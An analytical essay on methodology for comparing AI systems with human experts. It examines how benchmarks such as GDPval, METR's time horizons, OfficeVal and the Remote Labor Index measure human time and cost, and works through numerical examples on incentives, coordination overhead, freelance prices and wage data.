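If a system is 90 times as fast as the median expert, it would be about 33 times as fast as an expert who works 2.7 times as fast as the median, and about 245 times as fast as one who takes 2.7 times as long. This range overstates the effect of skill, because some of the spread between attempts is luck, and a person who is quick on one task may be slow on the next.

Zhou and colleagues average the two shortest times for each task, which favours fast workers, but they recruited junior staff, who are probably slower than experienced ones. These choices shift the ratio in opposite directions, and finding out which effect is larger would require timing experienced office workers on the same tasks.

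Cost ratios may be less sensitive to skill than speed ratios, because fast experts often charge more. Suppose a junior accountant takes ten hours over a set of accounts and charges $40 an hour. A senior colleague takes four hours and charges $95 an hour. An AI system does the work in six minutes for $2. The junior takes 100 times as long as the AI system and the senior 40 times as long, but their work costs 200 and 190 times as much.

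| Expert | Hours | Hourly price | Human cost | Speed ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior accountant | 10 | $40 | $400 | 100 | 200 |
| Senior accountant | 4 | $95 | $380 | 40 | 190 |

Replacing the junior accountant with the senior one lowers the speed ratio by 60% but the cost ratio by only 5%. The cost ratio stays the same if an expert who works k times as fast also charges k times as much per hour. In practice, hourly rates may rise more or less than speed, since clients also pay for reputation and fewer mistakes.

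This protection disappears if researchers multiply everyone's hours by one standard wage. At $40 an hour, the senior accountant's four hours would cost $160 and the cost ratio would fall to 80. GDPval has a milder form of this problem because it prices its highly experienced experts' time at the median wage for their occupation. If they work faster and earn more than a typical colleague, the calculation underestimates the cost of human work.

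### Pay and effort

A capable expert may still work slowly or give up. METR gave baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, but its researchers acknowledge that the scheme often made quitting the better choice.

An example shows why this affects long tasks most. Suppose a baseliner expects that eight more hours on a task will give a 50% chance of a $400 bonus, which is worth $25 an hour. Other available tasks take an hour and offer an 80% chance of a $50 bonus, which is worth $40 an hour. A sensible baseliner would abandon the long task, even though half the people in that position would have finished it. The bonus would have to rise to $640 to make staying equally attractive.

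This supports the suggestion in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* that well-paid people would do much better on the longest tasks. Higher pay wouldn't help a baseliner who failed for lack of expertise, but the pay scheme gives a good reason to expect some improvement, and it would be largest on the tasks where METR has the fewest successful attempts.

Better pay might not shorten the recorded human time. It might make quick people quicker, but it would also persuade slower people to finish, and their long times would enter the average. The AI system's speed ratio could therefore rise even as people succeed more often.

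Zhou and colleagues offered OfficeVal workers bonuses for working quickly. Each day, the quickest quarter of workers whose files met the quality requirements could earn 1.5 times the base salary, and the next quarter 1.25 times. A senior expert checked every file. Workers whose file failed had to revise it, which added to their total time, and they got no points towards the bonus.

Hurrying was still worth some risk. If two workers passed the check in similar times, each got 1.5 points, but if one took over 30% longer than the other, the faster worker got 2 and the slower one got 1. A worker who could get clearly ahead by rushing would gain on average as long as

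2 × (1 − q) > 1.5

where q is the chance of failing the check. That is true whenever q is below one in four. The scheme probably produced faster work than an ordinary office would, and perhaps rougher work too, although the check limits this.

### When the human also uses AI

Many professionals now use AI every day, so researchers have to decide whether the human baseline should include it. METR's original suite contains both kinds of baseline. Baseliners on HCAST tasks were not allowed to use AI tools for the work, and METR discarded attempts that broke this rule. Baseliners on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems, were allowed to use AI tools. Because their time was fixed, the tools could raise their scores but not shorten their recorded hours. To succeed at these tasks, an AI system therefore had to match people who already had help from AI, which makes its success more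 impressive.

Zeinali and colleagues compared unaided and AI-assisted expert work on the 220 public GDPval tasks. The assisted experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 through a chat website. They took about 23% less time on average, weighting occupations by economic importance, even though their times include waiting for the AI's answers.

If nothing else changed, this would lower a speed ratio of 100 to 77. But the assisted experts also produced better work, which GLM-5.2, the strongest AI model in the study, equalled or beat about half as often as it did the unaided work. The average time saved per task fell by 65%, from 1.64 hours to about 0.57. The lower success rate alone would have cut the saving roughly in half, so the higher quality of the assisted work reduced the saving more than the experts' faster pace did.

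Different people produced the two versions, so the 23% is not purely an effect of AI; the assisted experts may have been faster or slower to begin with. On some tasks they took longer than the unaided experts. The comparison is still useful to a company whose staff already use AI. Where GLM-5.2 matched the assisted expert's work, it took about 84% less time, so full automation was around six times as fast on those tasks, not counting any human checking.

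Unaided baselines are becoming harder to collect. In the follow-up to its 2025 developer trial, METR recruited 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks, and again randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

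A few missing tasks can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 with AI, so AI makes the developer 2.1 times as fast. If the developer leaves the longest task out of the comparison, the totals are 18 and 16.2 hours, and the speedup falls to 1.1 times.

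When a developer runs several AI agents at once, the time spent on each task is unclear. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for two hours and all three finish their tasks, each of which would take three hours by hand. If the developer reports two hours for each task, the work appears to go 1.5 times as fast. If the developer divides the two hours between the tasks, each takes 40 minutes and the ratio is 4.5. The 4.5 ratio is the correct measure of labour, while the 1.5 ratio measures how much faster the developer finished any single task.

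Researchers can get around people's reluctance to work without AI by letting everyone use it, as METR did in its November 2026 pilot. The pilot's speed-up of 1.8 is for Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much faster people worked than they would have without AI. Researchers could estimate that by linking several such comparisons. If an earlier study had found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working unaided on the same task, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. But at least one of the linked studies would need people to work without AI.

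*we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests using an engineer without AI in 2022 as a fixed standard. Researchers would estimate how long each task would have taken that engineer, such as 80 hours for a basic program that runs JavaScript code, and then time people doing it with the newest AI tools. Timing people on fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists in a field such as cybersecurity.

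This avoids asking anyone to give up AI, and the standard wouldn't change as people's habits do. The disadvantage is that the human baseline becomes an estimate, although errors in it wouldn't affect comparisons between successive AI models on the same tasks.

### Reporting who did the work

Readers can adjust for these differences only if researchers describe the people they timed, and in other areas of AI testing, many don't. *HumanVQA (2026)* examined reports on 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

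*STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, lists the details to report about a human baseline. These are the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI one. These requirements work just as well for office tasks and software. The table applies some of them to METR's original time-horizon study and to OfficeVal.

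| Requirement | METR | OfficeVal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Gives the number of attempts instead | 20 |
| Qualifications | About five years' relevant experience on average | Basic office skills, checked with an interview and sample tasks |
| Resources | Same computing environment as the AI; AI tools banned in HCAST but allowed in RE-Bench | No language models |
| Human result used | Geometric mean of successful times, or average score after about eight hours | Mean of the two shortest times, and the highest score |

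The number of people matters because several attempts by one slow person don't provide independent evidence about how long a task takes. METR's 558 attempts at its longer tasks could come from a few dozen people or a few hundred. OfficeVal does report the number, but its 20 workers produced at least 200 task times, so a few unusually quick people could have influenced many of the results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks researchers to justify summarizing human results differently from AI results. Zhou and colleagues explain that they chose the best human submission because quality varies a lot between workers. A reader who wants to know how an AI system compares with an ordinary junior worker would still need the average human score.

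Researchers who report speed and cost ratios should also report how well the people knew the project and how they were paid. Zhou and colleagues publish their bonus rules in enough detail to work out when rushing was worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues describe METR's bonuses only in outline, but their contractor experiment directly measured how much familiarity can matter, which OfficeVal did not.

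## Which work is counted: briefing, coordination, review and revision

Two studies can time equally skilled people and get different hours if one counts only the work on a document and the other counts everything from the request to the document's acceptance. Suppose the finance director of a chain of shops wants a report on which branches to close. The director briefs an analyst, who gets sales figures and leases from a colleague and writes the report, asking the director a few questions along the way. The analyst's manager reviews the draft, the analyst revises it, and the director approves it.

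The analyst spends 8 hours writing the report, but the whole job takes 14.5 hours of labour across everyone involved. If an AI system writes the report in six minutes, it is 80 times as fast when only the analyst's writing is counted and 145 times as fast when everyone's labour is counted.

The main benchmarks cover little besides the writing. GDPval's and METR's tasks start from complete instructions, as do the 240 freelance projects, ranging from animations to floor plans, in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the labour hours from the example and shows which stages each benchmark's tasks include.

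| Stage | Hours | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | 1 | Already in the prompt | Already in the brief | Already in the instructions |
| Gathering files | 1.5 | Supplied | Supplied | Mostly supplied |
| Doing the work | 8 | Included | Included | Included |
| Asking and answering questions | 1 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Review by a superior | 1 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
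| Revision after review | 1.5 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Approval | 0.5 | Graders judge the result | Evaluators judge the result | A program scores the result |

GDPval's second ratio includes an expert's review of the AI system's output but no review of the human's work, although Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the person who did it or a supervisor would commonly check such work.

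### Coordination before the clock starts

Benchmark designers do much of the coordination before anyone attempts a task. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers, asked them for explanations and missing files where necessary, and set out every brief under the same three headings. They excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, such as project management and tutoring. They kept 240 of the roughly 550 projects they collected. The AI agents then received the finished brief and an instruction not to ask questions.

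Kwa and colleagues had at least one person complete each of METR's tasks from the instructions to check that it was possible. They left these trial attempts out of the human baselines, so the human time doesn't include any time these testers lost to confusing instructions.

This preparation makes the test fairer, because a vague brief would make it hard to tell whether a system lacked skill or had guessed wrong about what the client wanted. But it also removes jobs whose requirements become clear only through discussion. Graders rated 89% of the public GDPval tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. This suggests that the finished briefs are good, but it doesn't measure how many conversations it normally takes to produce one.

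The human hours in the Remote Labor Index may include conversations with clients. Clients had paid for most of the projects, and the freelancers reported how long each one took, an average of 28.9 hours. If they spent a fifth of that time on messages and changes the client asked for, the work itself took 23.1 hours. The AI agents did none of this extra work, so dividing 28.9 hours by their running time would exaggerate their speed. GDPval's stated times have the same problem if experts reported the time for the original job.

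METR's short tasks include a different kind of overhead. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats this as strong evidence that the human times are too long. This is correct for the time spent on METR's submission procedure, which an ordinary employee would never need to learn. But reading the instructions is part of the job for anyone who receives a new task, though an employee who does the same task every week can skip it.

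Leaving out coordination may also make AI systems look more capable. Kwa and colleagues expect that working with others would make tasks harder. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of real-world complication and found that AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than on the less messy ones, though they improved at a similar rate on both. Witkin notes that no system succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been the main result. Those systems are now old, and the comparison can't show how much difficulty coordination adds because none of the tasks involved working with another autonomous agent.

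### GDPval's shortened prompts

To test the effect of an incomplete briefing, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse than with the full prompts. The model struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

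The result shows that whoever wrote the full prompts had already done a useful part of the job. The experiment didn't measure how long people take to write the missing details, so it doesn't show what that part costs. Patwardhan and colleagues also report no human attempts at the shortened tasks, so experts might have produced worse work too, or needed an extra hour to produce equally good work.

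GPT-5 had to complete each task without asking questions. An analyst who doesn't know which column of a spreadsheet contains net sales can send a two-minute message to find out, and an AI system could do the same if someone were available to answer. The test therefore probably overstates the harm that a short brief would do in an office. But it understates the work of briefing, because the model received the reference files, which someone in a real company would have had to find. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its results aren't comparable with GPT-5's win rate of 39.0% on the final set.

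A follow-up study could time people as they write the missing details. Suppose that takes 20 minutes per task and raises the share of usable outputs from 30% to 39%. Redoing a GDPval task by hand takes 404 minutes on average, so the better brief would save

0.09 × 404 = 36 minutes

of rework per task. The 20 minutes would be well spent, but they would belong in the cost of using the AI system.

### Counting overhead on both sides

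Leaving out briefing, questions and review understates the cost of human work. If a report takes 8 hours of paid labour without these tasks and 14.5 hours with them, the company needs to budget for 14.5 hours.

But an AI system also needs a request, files and someone to approve the result. The ratio of 145 comes from adding 6.5 hours to the human side alone, as if nobody had to tell the system what the director wants or read its report. A fair comparison counts people's time in both cases. In this table, the director accepts the AI system's report after one round of changes.

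| Stage | Labour hours with an analyst | Labour hours with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gathering files | 1.5 | 1 |
| Doing the work | 8 | 0 |
| Asking and answering questions | 1 | 0.25 |
| Review by a superior | 1 | 1.5 |
| Revision after review | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 4.5 |

The company now needs 4.5 hours of labour instead of 14.5, a reduction by a factor of 14.5 / 4.5 = 3.2. If the system had done the writing but left the other 6.5 hours of work unchanged, the factor would have been 14.5 / 6.5 = 2.2.

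AI can remove much of the time staff spend passing work to one another. Suppose a researcher, an analyst and a designer each do part of a report, and each of the two handovers takes two people half an hour. An AI system that does all three parts saves two person-hours of handovers as well as the time spent on the work.

Other overhead remains. The director still has to decide whether lost sales matter more than expiring leases, and may not know until a draft makes the choice clear. Somebody also has to approve the report as long as a person is responsible for closing the branches. An employee has to gather and send files such as the leases, unless the system has access to the company's records and can find them itself.

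Using AI can also create new overhead. In the table, the manager takes longer to review the AI system's draft than the analyst's because there is no colleague to ask how a figure was produced. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and working by hand. METR also warns that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the human time, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex. If a person used to step in ten times for six minutes each and now steps in five times for 12 minutes each, they still spend an hour.

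METR's pilot with two Claude models counted only the time people spent on one fixed task, so it excludes the time a company would spend choosing the task or approving the result.

### How much time goes on coordination

Researchers who want to add overhead to a human baseline have little evidence about how much to add. The professionals surveyed by Vidgen and colleagues said they spend 47% of their time on core activities. That leaves 53 / 47 = 1.13 hours of meetings, administration and other work for each hour of core work. At that rate, the analyst would spend 9 hours on other work in addition to the 8 hours of writing, for a total of 17.

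Applying the same share to GDPval's average of 404 minutes would give about 860 minutes and raise GPT-5's naive speed ratio from 90 to about 190. Both figures are probably far too high, because some of the other work, such as training or a weekly staff meeting, would happen whether or not the company needed that report.

The 47% figure is also self-reported. Calendars and message logs could provide measured times, but a calendar doesn't show how a two-hour meeting was divided among five projects. Law firms and consultancies often record their hours by client for billing. Researchers could ask for similar records from everyone who contributes to a deliverable, including the manager who spends ten minutes approving it. Records from a few dozen ordinary jobs would be more useful than a large survey, because they would show which hours went into each job.

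### Allowances for rest and delay

Factories have a formal way to add time that a stopwatch leaves out. Industrial engineers watch someone do a job and calculate its standard time, the time a normal worker should need under normal conditions:

standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance)

The pace rating is the observer's judgement of how fast the person worked, with 1 as the normal pace. The allowance covers rest, personal needs and unavoidable delays, such as waiting for a machine. If the analyst wrote the report in 8 hours of active time while working 10% faster than normal, an allowance of 15% gives

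8 × 1.1 × 1.15 = 10.1 hours

The AI system would then be 101 times as fast instead of 80. Some engineers define the allowance as a share of the whole working day, which changes the calculation to

8 × 1.1 / (1 − 0.15) = 10.4 hours

The difference is small here, but it grows with the allowance. At 40%, the first method gives 12.3 hours and the second 14.7.

Adding an allowance for breaks is a sensible way to convert active time into paid hours, since salaried staff are also paid during breaks. The allowance should apply only to active time, because self-reported times and AI running times may already include breaks or waiting.

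Briefing, review and approval still need to be recorded separately from the allowance. In the first calculation, the allowance adds 1.3 hours to the writing, while the other stages add 6.5 hours, some of them worked by other people. If the allowance were raised to cover every stage, readers couldn't separate coffee breaks from meetings that AI could make unnecessary.

Pace ratings are much less useful for office work, because an observer can see whether someone is packing boxes quickly but not whether someone is thinking quickly. Pace is also hard to infer from incentives. The speed bonuses offered to METR's baseliners suggest that they worked faster than normal, but they also earned $50 to $100 an hour. According to Witkin, only the fastest person on each task received the bonus, so most would have earned more by working slowly. Timing several people on the same task is a better way to find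 a normal pace.

### Projects that last weeks or months

On long projects, a large saving in labour may bring the delivery date forward only a little. Suppose a consultant's study takes 80 hours of work, or two full weeks, and the client takes another four weeks to send data and comment on drafts. The consultant works for other clients in the meantime, so the waiting adds nothing to the labour. An AI system that does the consultant's part in one hour is 80 times as fast, but it shortens the whole project only from six weeks to about four, which makes the project about 1.5 times as fast.

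Adding people has a different effect, because it shortens the schedule but increases the labour. One person working alone for 40 hours a week finishes a 400-hour project in ten weeks. Four people who each spend six hours a week coordinating with one another have 34 hours left for the project, so they finish in

400 / (4 × 34) = 2.9 weeks

The team delivers the work 71% sooner than one person would, but the company pays for about 471 hours instead of 400. An AI system that replaces the whole team also removes the 71 hours of coordination. A comparison that uses one person's 400 hours as the human baseline understates the labour saved by 15% and overstates the client's wait without AI by a factor of 3.4.

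Time spent outside core work complicates forecasts about AI systems that can do a month of work. Kwa and colleagues take a month to be 167 working hours. A professional who spends only 47% of those hours on core work would need about 2.1 months to finish a 167-hour task. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees are often starting to finish onboarding and produce useful work by then. They suggest that an AI system with a one-month horizon could learn about an organisation in the same way. It could then take over some of the briefing by reading old reports and correspondence instead of waiting for a manager to explain them.

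It isn't clear what a time horizon would mean for still longer projects. In a January 2026 note, METR points out that all of its tasks were self-contained, while most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person. Future tests could set the amount of feedback in advance, such as one hour a week, and count the manager's time for both the person and the AI system.

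## Freelance fees and contractor quotes as the human cost

If a client pays a freelancer $300 for a floor plan, the price covers all the work, including reading the brief, answering messages and making corrections, so nobody has to measure those stages separately. The client's acceptance of the plan also shows that it was good enough. If an AI system could produce an equally acceptable plan for $3, it would be 100 times cheaper, and timesheet errors would not affect that ratio.

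But a price also depends on things other than the work, such as where the freelancer lives, how many others want the job and how soon the client needs it done.

### Prices in the Remote Labor Index

The freelancers behind the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index reported costs as well as times. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 of them through Upwork, and got another 33 projects by contacting people whose work they found online. When a freelancer gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint.

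The cost is either what the freelancer earned or the freelancer's own estimate of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. Nobody paid the estimated prices, and the paper doesn't say how many of the costs are estimates.

| | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (hours) | 11.5 | 28.9 | 450 |
| Cost | $200 | $633 | $22,500 |

The projects took over 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total. The most expensive one accounts for 16% of that cost, and without it the mean cost would fall to about $535.

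Dividing the mean cost by the mean time gives

$633 / 28.9 hours = $22 an hour

The rate based on the medians is only $17. Both figures are approximate because about 26 projects have a cost but no time (95% of the projects have a cost, and 84% have a time). If those projects cost twice as much as the others on average, the rate for the others would be about $20.

Hourly pay varies widely between individual projects. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between cost and time on a logarithmic scale, and both roughly follow a log-normal distribution. Together with the means and medians, this implies that about two-thirds of the projects paid between $7 and $45 an hour. An estimate of a single project's price from its hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

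Having a price for each project also lets the researchers calculate how much money AI would save. Their measure, autoflation, adds up the cost of buying every project from the cheapest source that can do it:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful source) / (total human cost)

Manus, the best AI agent in the original 2025 test, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and accounted for only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total cost. The formula also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. An AI attempt cost $2.34 on average, so trying one agent on all 240 projects would cost about $560, a third of what Manus could have saved.

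### Quotes, bids and payments

A freelance job can have several prices. The asking quote is what the freelancer first asks for, the accepted bid is what the client agrees to, and the final payment is what the client pays in the end. Suppose a designer lists a rate of $50 an hour and expects a brochure to take 10 hours, which makes the asking quote $500. The designer bids $400 to win the job, and the client later pays another $40 for an extra page. The freelancing website charges the client 5% and the designer 10%. An AI system could make the brochure for $2.

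| Price | Amount | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asking quote | $500 | 250 |
| Accepted bid | $400 | 200 |
| Final payment | $440 | 220 |
| Client's total, including the website's fee | $462 | 231 |
| Designer's income after the website's fee | $396 | 198 |

The $462 the client pays is the right figure for estimating what AI would save the client. Freelancers who report their earnings may give the $396 they receive. If freelancers in the Remote Labor Index deducted a 10% fee before reporting their earnings, their clients paid an average of about $703 per project.

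The price also has to cover time spent looking for work. If the designer spends half an hour on each bid and wins one in eight, each job takes four hours of unpaid bidding on average. If the brochure then takes 12 hours, the designer earns $396 for 16 hours of work, or about $25 an hour, half the listed rate. Adding the four hours to the client's cost would count them twice, because the price already has to cover them.

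Changes to the job affect only the final payment, and only if the client agrees to pay for them. A designer who adds an extra page for free works longer for the same money, so the price understates the amount of work, although it is still what the client paid.

Reputation affects both quotes and bids. A newcomer may work at a loss to get a first good review, while someone with a hundred good reviews can charge more for the same job. A client can get the newcomer's low price but can't count on finding it again.

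Final payments for accepted work also leave out the cost of failed hires. If one freelancer in ten fails to deliver after receiving half the fee, the client makes an average of 0.11 failed hires for each successful one, which adds about 5.6% to the cost and delays the work. Quotes leave this out too.

### Why $22 an hour is low

The Remote Labor Index includes 3D animation, architecture and product design, which all take years to learn. Yet its human cost of $22 an hour is less than half of GDPval's $54.

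The freelancers' Upwork histories suggest that they usually earn even less. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site and earned an average of $23,364, or about $10 an hour. If the hours leave out some fixed-price jobs, the true hourly rate is lower still. But these totals include the freelancers' earliest and probably worst-paid jobs. The freelancers may also have sold the researchers some of their best work, and some of the more expensive projects may have come from outside Upwork.

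Location probably explains much of the low rate. Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, studied about 100,000 workers on a large online job platform, where people in 183 countries could compete for the same jobs. A worker's country explained over a third of the variation in wages, more than twice as much as all the other recorded characteristics of workers, employers and jobs combined. Indian workers' wages averaged a third of American workers'.

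If an American freelancer charges $300 for a job and an Indian freelancer charges $100, an AI system that does it for $2 is 150 times cheaper than the American and 50 times cheaper than the Indian. Mazeika and colleagues don't report the freelancers' countries. If Americans and Indians each worked half the hours, and Americans were paid three times as much, the average of $22 an hour would combine rates of $33 and $11.

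Wages on the platform rose with income per person in the worker's country, but much less than proportionally. Brinatti and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.21, so workers in a country ten times as rich earn about 62% more:

10^0.21 = 1.62

They found a very similar relationship between US states, and the differences between countries remained after they accounted for workers' characteristics and occupations. They conclude that online wages partly depend on what people could earn locally. A low price is therefore not good evidence of low skill.

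The hours may be wrong too. If freelancers overstated their time by 50%, the true rate would be $33 an hour, although the clients' costs would stay the same. The prices are also too low for today's buyers, because Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation. Most projects with a known date were finished within the five years before the study. If freelance prices have risen by 20% since then, $22 an hour would now be about $26.

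### Prices that researchers pay or estimate

Researchers who hire freelancers for a study can record the payment themselves. Wang and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to Upwork freelancers and AI agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The freelancers therefore cost about 26 and 10 times as much, respectively, as these 2025 systems.

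Wang and colleagues say how they chose the workers, but not how they agreed on the pay. The $24.79 is a competitive price for those tasks if the workers bid against one another, but it partly reflects the study's budget if the researchers offered a fixed fee. Workers may also have asked for more because the researchers recorded their screens. The payment didn't always buy a fully correct result, since the workers averaged 84.6% on the automated checks. GPT-4o scored 34.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.3%.

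Most of the prices in OfficeVal are estimates. Zhou and colleagues had real prices for only about 20% of its 100 office tasks, based on what practitioners had paid for similar work online. For the others, three experts each estimated a price from the occupation, the complexity of the task and typical pay.

The researchers then sorted the three estimates by size and compared the two gaps between them. If one gap was at least twice the other, they dropped the estimate on the far side of the larger gap and averaged the remaining two. For example, estimates of $4, $5 and $9 give $4.50 instead of $6. The rule removes many ordinary estimates as well as the clear outliers it is meant to remove. If the three estimates were drawn uniformly at random from a range, it would drop one of them two-thirds of the time. When prices have a long upper tail, the rule will probably drop high estimates more often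 than low ones, making the human cost too low.

The average price is $6.86, or about 47 yuan, for work that took 2.32 hours. That is less than $3 an hour, which makes the cost ratios small. GLM-5.2, the best-scoring AI model, cost $1.48 per task, so the human work cost 4.6 times as much. At the Remote Labor Index's $22 an hour, the same tasks would cost about $51 and the ratio would be 34. At GDPval's $54 an hour, which comes from US wage statistics, the ratio would be about 85.

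None of these prices is wrong in itself. A Chinese office that can get the work done for 47 yuan has little to gain from a system costing $1.48, especially if someone has to check the result. But readers elsewhere can't apply the ratio of 4.6 to their own offices or compare it directly with GDPval's ratio of 474 for GPT-5.

### Price and difficulty in SWE-Lancer

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer uses software jobs from Upwork with their real payments instead of estimated prices. The jobs include programming tasks and management decisions. The benchmark can therefore measure how much of the available money an AI model would have earned, as well as how many jobs it completed.

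The prices of SWE-Lancer jobs did not correlate significantly with the success of OpenAI's o1 model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this surprising, because SWE-Lancer seems to test much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. The prices are probably a poor measure of how many hours the jobs take. Researchers could check this by timing people on a few dozen of them.

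Price and hours are probably only weakly related. The people who run a software project set the price as a bounty, a reward for whoever fixes the problem. They might offer more because a fault is urgent or because nobody took the job at a lower price, even if the repair takes only an hour.

The jobs were also not a random sample of a company's work. In a forum comment, *naterush's shortform*, naterush points to discussions at Expensify, a company whose software problems appear in the benchmark. In one, someone doubted that a problem suited outside contractors and asked whether it was self-contained enough for a bounty. This selection favours jobs that need little knowledge of the company's code, so the prices are a poor guide to what its other programming work would cost.

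In OfficeVal, by contrast, all five AI models and the best human submissions scored lower on more expensive tasks. GLM-5.2 averaged 17.9% when every task counted equally but 13.6% when tasks counted in proportion to their price, and the best human submissions fell from 27.8% to 21.1%. But the experts considered complexity when they estimated most of those prices, so some connection between price and difficulty was almost guaranteed.

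METR advises against using freelance prices to measure an AI system's ability. For SWE-Lancer, it suggests reporting the share of the money earned or a simple average success rate. The weak correlation is a much smaller problem for a cost comparison. If a company paid $1,000 for a repair that an AI system could have done for $5, the system would have saved it $995, even if the repair was easy.

### When to use a freelancer's price

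A freelancer's quote is the right human cost for someone who would otherwise hire that freelancer. A small publisher without a designer might get quotes of $300 and $450 for a book cover. If it would choose the $450 designer because the cheaper one's work isn't good enough, the human cost is $450 plus any fees charged by the hiring website. The time the publisher spends on briefing and checking counts toward both the human cost and the AI cost.

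Researchers can get similar figures by sending the same brief to several freelancers and asking for current quotes. They should report each freelancer's country, whether the quote includes revisions and whether the freelancer plans to use AI. Paying for some of the jobs would show how much final payments differ from the quotes. Buying a tenth of the Remote Labor Index's projects again would cost about $15,000 at the index's average price.

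A quote is less useful to a company whose own employee does the work, because using AI saves the company some of that employee's time rather than a freelancer's fee. METR compares a contractor to a new employee, and the fee also has to cover the time the contractor spends learning about the company.

Prices can't replace missing data on human hours. Freelancers in the Remote Labor Index reported a median of 11.5 hours per project, but dividing the median project cost of $200 by GDPval's $54 an hour gives only 3.7 hours. Using that estimate would make an AI system's speed ratio less than a third of what it should be.

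Falling freelance fees can also make AI look less cost-effective, even if neither the freelancers nor the AI systems have changed. Brinatti and colleagues found that a freelancer's wage fell by about 0.5% for every 1% fall in competitors' wages caused by events abroad. Competition from AI may have a similar effect, though their study didn't test that. If designers respond to cheap AI by cutting a $200 fee to $100, a system that costs $2 goes from 100 times cheaper to 50 times cheaper. Anyone who tracks these ratios over several years should record the designers' hours as well as their fees.

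## Wages, employer costs and billing rates as the human cost

Most office work is part of someone's job, and individual reports and spreadsheets have no set price, so their estimated cost depends on the hourly rate researchers choose.

GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) prices a 404-minute task at $361, or about $54 an hour, using median wages in 44 occupations. Occupations with longer tasks have more weight in that hourly figure. With the same wages, it prices a 109-minute review at $86, or about $47 an hour. The rate for reviews is lower, evidently because the occupations with the longest tasks pay better and have less weight in the average for reviews.

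A wage is the lowest of several rates that can be used to measure the human cost. The employer also pays for benefits and taxes, and a client who buys the work from a firm also pays for the firm's offices, unbilled hours and profit.

### What the official wage figures measure

GDPval's wages come from a survey of employers by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the survey covers about 830 occupations and combines three years of data from a sample of 1.1 million workplaces. About two-thirds of the workplaces respond, and a statistical model fills in the missing data using similar workplaces.

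The survey counts gross pay for normal hours, including commissions, tips and bonuses tied to production. It leaves out overtime, other bonuses and the cost of benefits. If a banker earns a salary of $150,000 and a discretionary year-end bonus of $75,000, the survey counts $72 an hour instead of $108.

The official wage figures also exclude the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms. Partners are often the best-paid people in law and accounting, so the official median for those professions may be well below what an experienced practitioner earns.

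Annual salaries are converted to hourly wages by assuming a 2,080-hour year, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. A consultant with a salary of $124,800 therefore has an official wage of $60 an hour. If the consultant works 50 hours a week for 48 weeks, the salary comes to $52 per hour worked.

The median worker may also be less experienced than the job title suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook on the survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, says that trainees count in the occupation they are training for.

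### Expert hours at a median wage

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what their highly experienced experts cost. But a worker on the median wage would probably take longer, because less experienced people look more things up, have fewer old files to adapt and make more mistakes that need correcting.

Suppose GDPval's experts earn 1.4 times the median wage, and a typical worker takes 1.5 times as long as they do.

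| Who does the task | Hours | Hourly wage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced expert | 6.7 | $75 | $505 |
| Typical worker | 10.1 | $54 | $541 |
| GDPval's calculation | 6.7 | $54 | $361 |

An expert or a typical worker would each cost at least 40% more than the published figure, which combines an expert's speed with a typical worker's pay. A senior colleague may also need to do more checking of the typical worker's draft, which would raise the cost further.

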